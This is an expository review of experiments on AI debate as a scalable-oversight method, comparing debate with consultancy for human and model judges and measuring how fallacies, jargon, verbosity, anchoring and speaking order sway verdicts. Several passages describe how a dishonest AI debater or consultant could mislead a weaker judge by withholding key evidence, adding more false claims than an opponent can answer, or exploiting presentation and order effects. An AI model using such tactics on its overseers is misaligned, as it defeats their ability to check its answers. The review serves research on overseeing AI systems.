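In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 judges with mainstream views of COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether specific claims about the disease were true, for instance that homemade cloth masks stop aerosols less well than surgical masks. A believer in masks could easily get that claim wrong, and the two groups started with similar accuracy. Two copies of GPT-4o, supplied with sources to cite, argued for and against each claim over three rounds, and the judge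 could question them.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9% among mainstream judges but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics, so debate's advantage over consultancy among sceptics was only 4.7 points and could be due to chance.

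*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, covers ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about, such as mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and lab-grown embryo models. The pandemic, by contrast, is something most people remember and many had already made up their minds about. The researchers wrote ten pairs of statements on each topic, with one true and one false statement in each pair, and matched them in length and detail. One pair on supersonic aircraft concerns American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

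Each judge took part once. Judges first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had three turns of at most 100 words. There was no hidden document and no tool for checking quotations, and judges had agreed not to look anything up.

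Among the 92 judges who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Weaker AI models that judged the same debates mostly showed no comparable gain.

Judges' accuracy before the debate was 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had designed each false specific statement to fit the false general belief, and they balanced the sample so that about half of the judges held that belief. After the debate, accuracy rose from 20% to 44.4% among these misinformed judges and from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges with the correct general belief.

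The debate group's low starting accuracy left it more room to improve. The consultancy group started higher, partly because fewer of its members held the false general belief. The number of judges who changed their minds is more informative. Debate did not correct a larger share of mistakes than consultancy, but it led far fewer judges to give up a right answer. In debate, 19 of the 54 judges who started out wrong (35%) switched to the right answer, and 4 of the 38 who started out right (11%) switched to the wrong one. In consultancy, 16 of 39 (41%) switched to the right answer and 18 of 41 (44%) switched to the wrong one.

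Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern. Among judges who started out right and highly confident, 13% abandoned the right answer after a debate and 27% after a consultancy. Judges who started out wrong corrected themselves about as often after a debate as after a consultancy, whatever their initial confidence.

An accuracy of 57.6% is still low. With only 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten points, so the evidence that debate improved their judgement is stronger than the evidence that it made them reliable. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and had no experts check them. To test whether the correction carried over, they showed another 89 judges a debate and then asked them about a different aspect of the same topic. These judges scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance.

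### Why the early trials found nothing

The four trials that included consultancy agree closely on the difference it makes, although their final accuracies range from 58% to 88%.

| Trial | Evidence available to the judge | Compared with | Accuracy in comparison | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Whole story for 90 seconds | Story and quotations | No clear difference | No clear difference |
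| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Whole story for up to five minutes | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations only | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations only | Consultancy | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sources cited by the debaters | Consultancy | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Debaters' statements only | Consultancy | 48.8% | 57.6% |

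Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for the earlier null results. Judges in 2022 could skim the story and may have paid little attention to the arguments. They also could not ask questions. Finally, the exchanges ended after at most one rebuttal, so a writer could make a misleading claim in the last turn without having to defend it.

Later trials count against the second of these. Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate with and without asking questions, and the judges in the 2026 trial only read a finished debate. Length may matter more, since a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates came from judges who stopped after a single round, before either side could reply. But Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024)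 an AI judge was equally accurate after one turn and after two.

Judges' access to the evidence and the choice of comparison better explain the difference in results. Parrish and colleagues gave their judges the quotations in the comparison condition too, so their trials measured only what the arguments added. Khan and colleagues' unaided judges had neither quotations nor arguments, so the 28-point gain from debate includes whatever the quotations contributed. Parrish and colleagues also did not test consultancy. A single argument for a false answer might well have misled their judges, in which case debate would have looked good by comparison. The null and positive results are therefore compatible, because the two studies measured different things.

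### Does debate only deliver hidden evidence?

Michael and colleagues found that judges were ten percentage points less accurate with human consultants than with human debaters, even though the consultants revealed more of the story (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5% for the debaters). The amount of evidence revealed therefore cannot explain the advantage of debate. This counts against the simplest version of the objection that debate is only an inefficient way to search the text for passages the judge cannot see.

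But it matters which passages the judge sees. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the line that would disprove its case. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same in 74% of theirs. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote that line. Much of the benefit of debate may therefore still come from delivering evidence, with the opponent ensuring that the judge gets the right evidence.

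Michael and colleagues also suggest that debate helps because a judge has some reason to believe a claim, even without a quotation, if an opponent who knows the story doesn't challenge it. That would explain how their debaters could convince judges with less text from the story, though the researchers did not test this effect separately.

In these reading tasks, the debaters' arguments may have added little to the quotations. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. When Khan and colleagues tested an AI judge, it was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Free argument made it easier for the dishonest debater to mislead the judge. No one ran that test with human judges, but Parrish and colleagues' human judges, who already had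 the quotations, were no more accurate when they also saw the arguments.

The 2026 trial shows that people can benefit from debate without a hidden document, though its debaters still supplied missing facts. One pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, which is nearly decisive for a judge who thinks that supersonic airliners never worked. The judge had to take this on trust because she had no verified quotation to check it against. The lack of verified quotations may be one reason accuracy was so much lower than in Khan and colleagues' trial. These researchers warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

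Debate has helped people who lacked information or background knowledge. None of these trials isolates the case where a judge has all the facts but cannot draw the right conclusion from them. Michael and colleagues saw little trouble from obfuscated arguments, but their questions depended on short passages of fiction rather than long chains of reasoning.

### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

In all four trials with consultancy, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this rule because it gives the judge the same even odds as a debate between a right and a wrong answer, and because it represents the worst case of RLHF. A real AI system may be right far more often, and a judge who hears only from such a system would do better than the judges in these trials.

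How much better depends on how judges respond to right and wrong advice. If the consultant argues for the correct answer in a share q of cases, the judge's accuracy is

q × a + (1 − q) × b,

where a is her accuracy when the consultant is right and b her accuracy when it is wrong. From the session counts that Rahman and colleagues give, a is about 84% and b about 37%. If their judges had responded in the same way to a more reliable consultant, consultancy would have matched the 70.1% accuracy of debate once the consultant was right in 70% of cases. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would have reached 79%.

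So the objection is correct about average accuracy. But a judge who accepted everything from that last consultant would be right 90% of the time, so her judgment is useful only if it catches errors in the other 10% of cases. She would catch only 37% of those errors. If debates on those questions went as they did in the trial, she would choose correctly about 70% of the time. This comparison may overstate debate's advantage, because the questions that a good model gets wrong are likely to be hard, and the honest debater may also argue badly on them.

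Consultancy in which the consultant argues for a random answer differs from debate in two ways: the judge hears only one side, and nobody replies to it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* separates the effects of these differences with "double consultancy", in which the judge gets a case for each answer but the two sides do not respond to each other. On easier questions, the AI judge was right 73.5% of the time after ordinary consultancy, 82.2% after double consultancy and 82.5% after debate. On harder questions, it was right 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7% of the time. Hearing both sides accounted for almost all of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones.

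None of these trials tested human judges with a double consultancy, or with a consultant that defended the answer it believed. The second trial by Parrish and colleagues came closest to measuring what rebuttal adds for people. Its judges answered once after reading the opening arguments and again after reading the rebuttals. They were right 72.8% of the time before the rebuttals and 72.2% after, but they had access to the story throughout.

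## How accurate weaker AI models are as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is based on 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from AI models. Models are cheap and fast enough to make experiments on that scale possible. Kenton and colleagues used models instead of people for this reason, and made about five million model calls for one study. A model can also judge the same debate twice with a single change, such as the order of the arguments, without remembering the first reading as a person would.

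Experiments that use weaker models as judges leave out the people whom debate is supposed to help. A weak model makes different mistakes from a person, and it may already know facts that a non-expert doesn't. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models mainly to answer questions directly, so weighing two opposed arguments is relatively unfamiliar to them. They also consider it a key uncertainty whether people will be able to follow the arguments of superhuman AI systems, and experiments with model judges can't settle that. But a model's accuracy as a judge matters in its own right, because in the 2018 plan a model would judge most of the training debates.

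### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Debate made most of Kenton and colleagues' model judges more accurate when a text was hidden from them. They were even more accurate when they could read the text.

When judges could see the same information as the debaters, the effect of debate on their accuracy depended on the judge. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and four models judged. GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate than when answering alone, while Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was less accurate after a debate, and so was Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself.

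Debate looked more useful when the stronger model chose which answer to defend. In that setting, judges caught far more of its wrong answers when an opponent replied than when the model argued alone, but they also rejected more of its right ones. Debate is therefore the better choice for a developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding mistakes.

### Checking programs and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues tested this use of debate in 2026 with newer models, comparing proposer-critic debate with open consultancy. In the debates, one copy of a stronger model solved the problem as the proposer, and another copy acted as the critic. The judge was a weaker model that could see the whole problem and the proposed solution.

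The problems came from two sets. The first has 976 competitive programming problems, and a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The second, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 puzzles in which the solver must work out from examples how one grid turns into another, then produce the next grid exactly.

Simple accuracy would have been a misleading measure of the judges. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all of them. It is right 80% of the time and has caught no mistakes. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. For each of these two classes,

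F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m),

where h is the number of solutions that the judge rightly put in the class, f the number it wrongly put there, and m the number it should have put there but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. The judge that accepts everything scores 160/180, or 0.89, on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

Debate raised macro-F1 substantially for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. The last column of the table shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of correct verdicts.

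| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge did its own check (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
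| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

Elasky and colleagues put the gains at 7 to 16 points, because the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 when they gave the judge simpler instructions. The tests on the last two pairs could have missed a gain of up to about three to five points.

In the three pairs that benefited, the share of incorrect solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. A proposer's explanation on its own tends to make a judge more willing to accept any solution, right or wrong. The critic can counter this by, for example, pointing to an input on which the program fails or an example grid that the proposed rule doesn't fit.

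### When a critic is worth having

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

A stronger model that is better at checking solutions than finding them may still not help as a critic, because the judge may check them just as well. In all five pairs, the critic could check more reliably than it could solve, with critics solving 60 to 74% of problems and classifying 76 to 91% of solutions correctly. In the two pairs where the critic's arguments didn't help the judge, the critic classified solutions no better than the judge did without seeing any arguments.

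The evidence that judges must also check the critic's claims is weaker. The gpt-oss judge did its own check in 82% of the sampled consultancies but only 31% of the debates, and tended to report the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony. But this happened only in the pairs whose critics were no better than their judges, where checking the critic more would have revealed little. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A developer who used the critic's answers without a judge would have got nearly the same labels. Checking would matter much more if the critic were trying to mislead, but these critics were free to agree with the proposer and were not trained to win.

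Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule. The three pairs that benefited were the most capable, and two of them worked on the puzzles, which are much harder than the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the effect of the critic's advantage over the judge from these other differences.

Rebuttals did not measurably help the judges. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time as judges who saw the full debate. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three turns to one. A developer who only needs a verdict could save money by asking for a single critique, though longer exchanges might still be useful for training debaters.

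Adding a second consultant without a critic didn't help either. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues had two consultants each defend their own solution. Compared with a single consultant, this made no clear difference to the stronger Qwen judge and lowered the weaker one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points. This is consistent with the benefit of double consultancy in the earlier reading experiments, because there the second consultant always argued for the opposite answer.

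### A better judge has less to gain

Elasky and colleagues then reused the first Qwen pair's debates but replaced the judge with a model as strong as the debaters. With this judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 for consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 for debate, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

Changing the judge's instructions had a similar effect. The original ones told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, work through an example and find a specific failing input before rejecting a solution. In cases where the judge overruled two debaters who both thought the solution was correct, it had often invented a counterexample, sometimes through an arithmetic mistake. When the researchers removed these instructions, the original judge's score rose by 8.2 points after consultancy but only 1.4 points after debate. With both the stronger judge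 and the simpler instructions, the advantage of debate was 1.9 points and could have been chance.

Part of the original 14-point gain thus came from instructions that made the judge worse at consultancy. But the simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores by 2 to 7 points, apparently in part because that judge more often failed to give its verdict in a readable format.

An experiment like this also depends on a correct answer key. Two of the researchers had earlier used BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, and found that judges accepted 90% of the supposedly wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. Faulty tasks and tests were a large part of the problem. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote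 programs that gave ten, and the judge's decision to accept them was scored as an error. An automated review later flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

### Judges that may already know the answer

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used debates with assigned sides, whereas the programming and puzzle experiments let the critic choose its side. The model judges read debates about the same scientific and technological statements that the human judges saw, and also chose an answer before and after each debate.

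| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma-3-4B's fall are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell about as much after consultancy (from 84.4% to 76.6%) as it did after debate.

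All but one of the models in the table were more accurate after a debate than the people in the same study, who were right only 57.6% of the time, though Qwen2.5-7B was only slightly better. But debate didn't improve most of the models' accuracy. The researchers suggest that the facts were probably already in the models' training data, so the models learned little from the debates. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the model judges couldn't have known what was in the hidden story, and debate did help them.

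Prior knowledge can explain why a model gains little, but not why one gets worse. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, which started at almost the same accuracy, moved in opposite directions.

For the small models, much of the decline in accuracy came from the order of the arguments. The models saw every debate in both orders. Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 83.3%, which was above its starting accuracy, and 42.4%, which was far below it. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect when tested with beliefs written into its instructions, so its decline probably had another cause.

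Those instructions were an attempt to imitate people who start with a false belief. With a false general belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Misinformed people had gone from 20% to 44.4%. It is hard to know how much of the models' results reflects persuasion, because the instructions asked each model to answer from its assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons. A model that kept to the false belief may have given more weight to the first request.

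### Too small a gap, or too large

The researchers also consider whether debate works best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. A judge nearly as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them, and a much weaker one can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Kenton and colleagues' results fit this pattern, because debate lowered accuracy for both the weakest judge and the one that matched the debaters. In the 2026 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 might have been too close in capability to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and the three small models too far below it.

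Human judges don't fit this explanation well. The researchers assume that the gap between judge and debater was larger for people than for most of the models, yet debate still helped people. People may be better at judging arguments than their knowledge of the subject suggests, or they may have had more facts to learn. The researchers call their own explanation tentative because they never varied the gap while keeping everything else the same.

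General ability may also be the wrong thing to measure. Elasky and colleagues compared how well the critic and the judge did at the actual task, classifying solutions, and this distinguished the pairs that benefited from those that didn't. That comparison is difficult to apply to debates with assigned sides. A critic that is free to agree provides useful evidence just by disagreeing, but when the rules require one debater to defend each answer, the judge learns nothing from the fact that an answer is defended and has to rely on assessing the arguments. This may be one reason why most of the models that judged debates about science didn't show the gains seen in the programming and puzzle experiments.

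Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the gap in ability in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by treating oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. They gave each model two Elo ratings, one for general ability and one for skill in that game. Skill in the game stays flat while a model is too weak to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the task. The same difference in general ability can therefore matter much more in one game than in another.

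Engels and colleagues use these curves to estimate how often a chain of oversight would succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so if a chain had two steps that each succeeded 72% of the time, both would succeed only about 52% of the time. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, which in an ordinary Elo contest would give the weaker player a 9% chance of winning, they estimate a success rate of 51.7% for debate. Their estimates for three other games were 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for a game about backdoors in computer code and 9.4% for a war game. All four rates were lower when the overseen systems were stronger.

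Debate had the highest estimated success rate in Engels and colleagues' study, but at that gap it would still fail almost half the time. This is compatible with Elasky and colleagues' finding that weaker judges gained more from a critic, because they measured improvement over consultancy, which can be large when the judge starts with low accuracy.

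## What sways judges apart from the truth

A judge can reach the wrong verdict even when the debate included everything she needed to reach the right one. She may accept a fallacy, a step of reasoning that can seem to support its conclusion but doesn't. For example, a man takes vitamin C, his cold goes away within a week, and he concludes that the vitamin cured it. Both facts are true, but the cold might have gone away just as fast without the vitamin.

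A judge may also reason well from a bad premise. Suppose a woman pays what a car with 40,000 miles on it is worth, unaware that the seller has wound the odometer back from 140,000. The seller could also have misled her without lying, by showing her the receipts for new tyres and brakes but not the one for flood repairs.

Finally, a judge may respond to how an argument is presented, such as its length, its jargon or the order in which it appears. For example, two plumbers might find the same fault and quote the same price. One says that a washer has worn out, the other says that "the sealing interface shows progressive degradation", and the customer hires the second because he sounds like an expert.

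Fallacies, false premises and persuasive presentation can all mislead a judge, but she needs different kinds of help with each. A careful reader can find a fallacy in the transcript of a debate, but to catch a false premise she needs outside evidence or an opponent who has it. To resist presentation, she has to ignore something that may not be wrong. Researchers don't always separate the three. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) tests whether AI-simulated justices challenge an advocate's fallacies, but two of the eight errors on its list are false statements about the facts or the law. The other six are bad inferences, such as mistaking correlation for causation.

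### Manipulating one side of a debate

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far fallacies and presentation move human judges. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The thief, Fiona Duncan, wore pointed heels that leave dents in the carpet, while the innocent Colonel Barrow wore a baggy suit with large pockets. One AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each debater had one turn to describe the case, one to make its accusation and one to rebut. The judges read only the debate, not the story.

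For each story, the researchers generated a plain debate and then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- The fallacy version relied on one of seven fallacies, such as inferring someone's whole character from a single outburst.
- The jargon version described ordinary facts in legal or technical language, so that a mistake about the time might become a "localized temporal inconsistency".
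- The anchoring version kept returning to one fact from the opening and measured everything else against it.
- The verbosity version was longer.

They did this to each side in turn and wrote two variants each time, which made

4 stories × (1 plain + 4 interventions × 2 sides × 2 variants) = 68 debates.

Half of the manipulations supported the true accusation, so the researchers could tell a shift towards the manipulated side from a shift towards the wrong answer.

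None of these interventions involved lying, because the debaters had to keep to the facts of the story. The verbosity version changed the content as well as the presentation, since its extra length came from a second reason with its own evidence. A judge who gives that reason some weight isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Liu and colleagues had 369 judges after excluding people who read too fast or failed a basic question about the story. Each judge read one debate and would earn a bonus for choosing the side that accused the culprit. The first side won 66.9% of verdicts when it was manipulated and 49.7% when the second side was. The average shift towards the manipulated side is half that difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

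| Intervention | Judges who read it | Shift towards the manipulated side, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 297 | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The interval for each separate intervention includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that fallacies on their own sway judges, but it doesn't rule out a large effect. It also found no evidence that the four effects differ in size.

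The 8.6 points come from comparing manipulated debates with each other, so they are not a gain over a plain debate. In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first side, slightly more than when that side was the manipulated one. Manipulation seems to have helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so this result could change with a larger group.

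Judges also had little idea who was guilty. The counts Liu and colleagues give imply that judges were right about 51% of the time in both the plain and the manipulated debates. The manipulation supported the right side as often as the wrong one, so there was no particular reason to expect average accuracy to fall. But presentation may matter more when judges are close to guessing than in debates like those of Khan and colleagues, where judges were usually right.

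The researchers also selected manipulations that worked. Six AI models judged every debate, and a manipulated version entered the study only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. If a version failed, they generated another. A typical manipulation would probably have swayed the judges less. But a debater that trains against a judge could try far more versions and keep the best.

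When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side, they left the other side's turns as they were in the plain debate. The opponent therefore never responded to the manipulation, and nobody told the judge that an argument was fallacious or that the jargon added nothing. The experiment measures how well judges resist these tactics unaided, and an opponent that pointed them out might reduce the effect.

### What the judges noticed

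After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked judges whether they had noticed biased debating, meaning features of an argument's style or reasoning that might sway a judge. In manipulated debates, 55% said they had, compared with 49% in plain debates. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the type of manipulation.

The judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. Noticing the manipulation may have protected the first group, but the judges were asked about it after giving their verdicts, so the verdicts may have influenced their answers. Someone who has just rejected a side is probably more willing to call it biased.

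Suppose 100 people judge a manipulated debate, none of them notices the manipulation, and 60 choose the manipulated side. Researchers then ask which side was more biased. If 15 of those 60 name the side they chose and 16 of the other 40 name the side they rejected, 31 people have "identified" the manipulated side, and 48% of them chose it. Of the remaining 69 people, 45 chose it, or 65%. These figures are almost the same as the real ones, even though noticing played no part. Careful readers might also be better at noticing manipulation and at resisting it, without one causing the other. To find out whether noticing helps, researchers would have to train some judges to notice manipulation and compare them with untrained judges.

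Judges who identified the manipulated side were no more accurate than the rest (52% versus 51%). Marking down the manipulated side couldn't help much in this experiment, because that side was right half the time. It would help more if dishonest debaters used such tactics more than honest ones.

Judges who were familiar with a type of manipulation chose the side that used it just as often as judges who weren't, and the most confident judges were right less than half of the time. One judge treated persuasiveness as evidence. In a debate about the necklace, this judge wrongly chose the verbose side, which accused the colonel, and explained that it "presents a more persuasive argument" because of the colonel's large pockets.

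Judges who said they relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Most of that difference comes from the necklace story, where dents in the carpet pointed to the thief. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Judges who cited it were also no better at resisting manipulation, and chose the manipulated side in 69% of the debates that had one.

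### Speaking first

Speaking order affected judges' accuracy much more than any of the four interventions did. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

Liu and colleagues balanced speaking order across the four stories but not within each story. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Comparing the two speaking positions therefore also means comparing two pairs of stories, and one pair may have produced debates that were easier to judge.

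Reader votes on the website that publishes the full stories give some reason to doubt that explanation. In one story of each pair, readers found the culprit much more suspicious than the innocent suspect, and in the other the difference was smaller. But a story that is easy to solve when read in full can still produce a confusing debate. Showing different judges the same debate in both orders would settle whether the order matters, as it did for the small AI judges whose accuracy fell sharply when the true argument came second.

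### How many claims, and whether they are true

Liu and colleagues' debaters had to keep to the facts, so their study provides little evidence about false premises. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some, though from conversations with a single persuader instead of debates. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

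The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinal of a major international competition, chosen the proposals themselves, and spent about eight paid hours researching them. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still trailed by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. Without that limit, it answered almost instantly with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half.

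The AI used this extra space to make more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers limited it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes of opinion. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (correlation 0.05). This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that people who hear many unfamiliar claims do not filter out the false ones.

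A debate would differ from Hackenburg and colleagues' study because both debaters could make claims at the same rate, and an opponent could tell the judge which claims were false. The study's policy questions also had no agreed right answer, so the researchers measured changes of opinion rather than mistakes.

Still, an opponent with a fixed number of words can't answer each of 37 claims. Michael and colleagues suggested that a judge has some reason to believe a claim if an informed opponent leaves it unchallenged. That reason disappears when there are more claims than the opponent has room to answer, and a dishonest debater could add false claims to make this happen. The word limits in most debate experiments restrict this tactic.

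When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to protect a debate judge, because she gives her verdict as soon as she has read the arguments.

### Model judges and skilled advocates

There is less evidence on whether model judges accept fallacies. The six models that Liu and colleagues used for screening gave 96 verdicts on the fallacy debates, and 23 moved towards the manipulated side. The screening guaranteed at least 16 of those 23, and some models may have changed their verdict by chance, so the count is a poor measure of how often fallacies work. GPT-5.4 moved towards the manipulated side in six of the 16 debates, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only one.

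*ArgBench* (2026), a set of tests of argument skills, includes examples of models misidentifying appeals to emotion. One such argument is that either there are objective rights and wrongs or torturing babies for fun could be right. Llama-3.3-70b called it a false dilemma, an argument that wrongly presents two options as the only ones. The mistake is understandable, and a model that misnames a fallacy has at least recognised that something is wrong with the argument.

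Forceful or early arguments may also sway judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) examines why model judges can become less reliable when they debate each other before deciding. It suggests that a model with a dominant tone can pull the others towards a fallacious argument, but supports this with individual cases instead of a measurement. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that AI-simulated jurors tend to keep their first impressions, and that an emotional statement can help or harm the defendant.

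The evidence that model judges favour skilled advocates is much stronger. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides in each case. Then 20 judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, decided between opposing arguments written by different models.

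Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so if the judges had ignored the arguments and decided on the facts alone, it should have won about half of the time. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for each advocate and n is the number of cases they argued against each other. If one wins 75 of 100 cases, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25, which is how far its win rate is above one half. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90%.

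These verdicts aren't necessarily mistakes, because the cases have no agreed right answer and a judge should listen to an advocate who finds a better legal argument. To test whether better legal arguments explained the results, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed the best points, the summary should have helped them catch up. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but only slightly, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In another test, two of the advocates each argued against a copy of themselves, and only one copy had the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, usually by a small margin. Legal content therefore has some effect, but the experiments don't show how much of the remaining advantage comes from style.

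Reversing the order of the arguments also changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Three judges consistently favoured the party that came first and five the party that came second, while the other 12 showed no clear preference.

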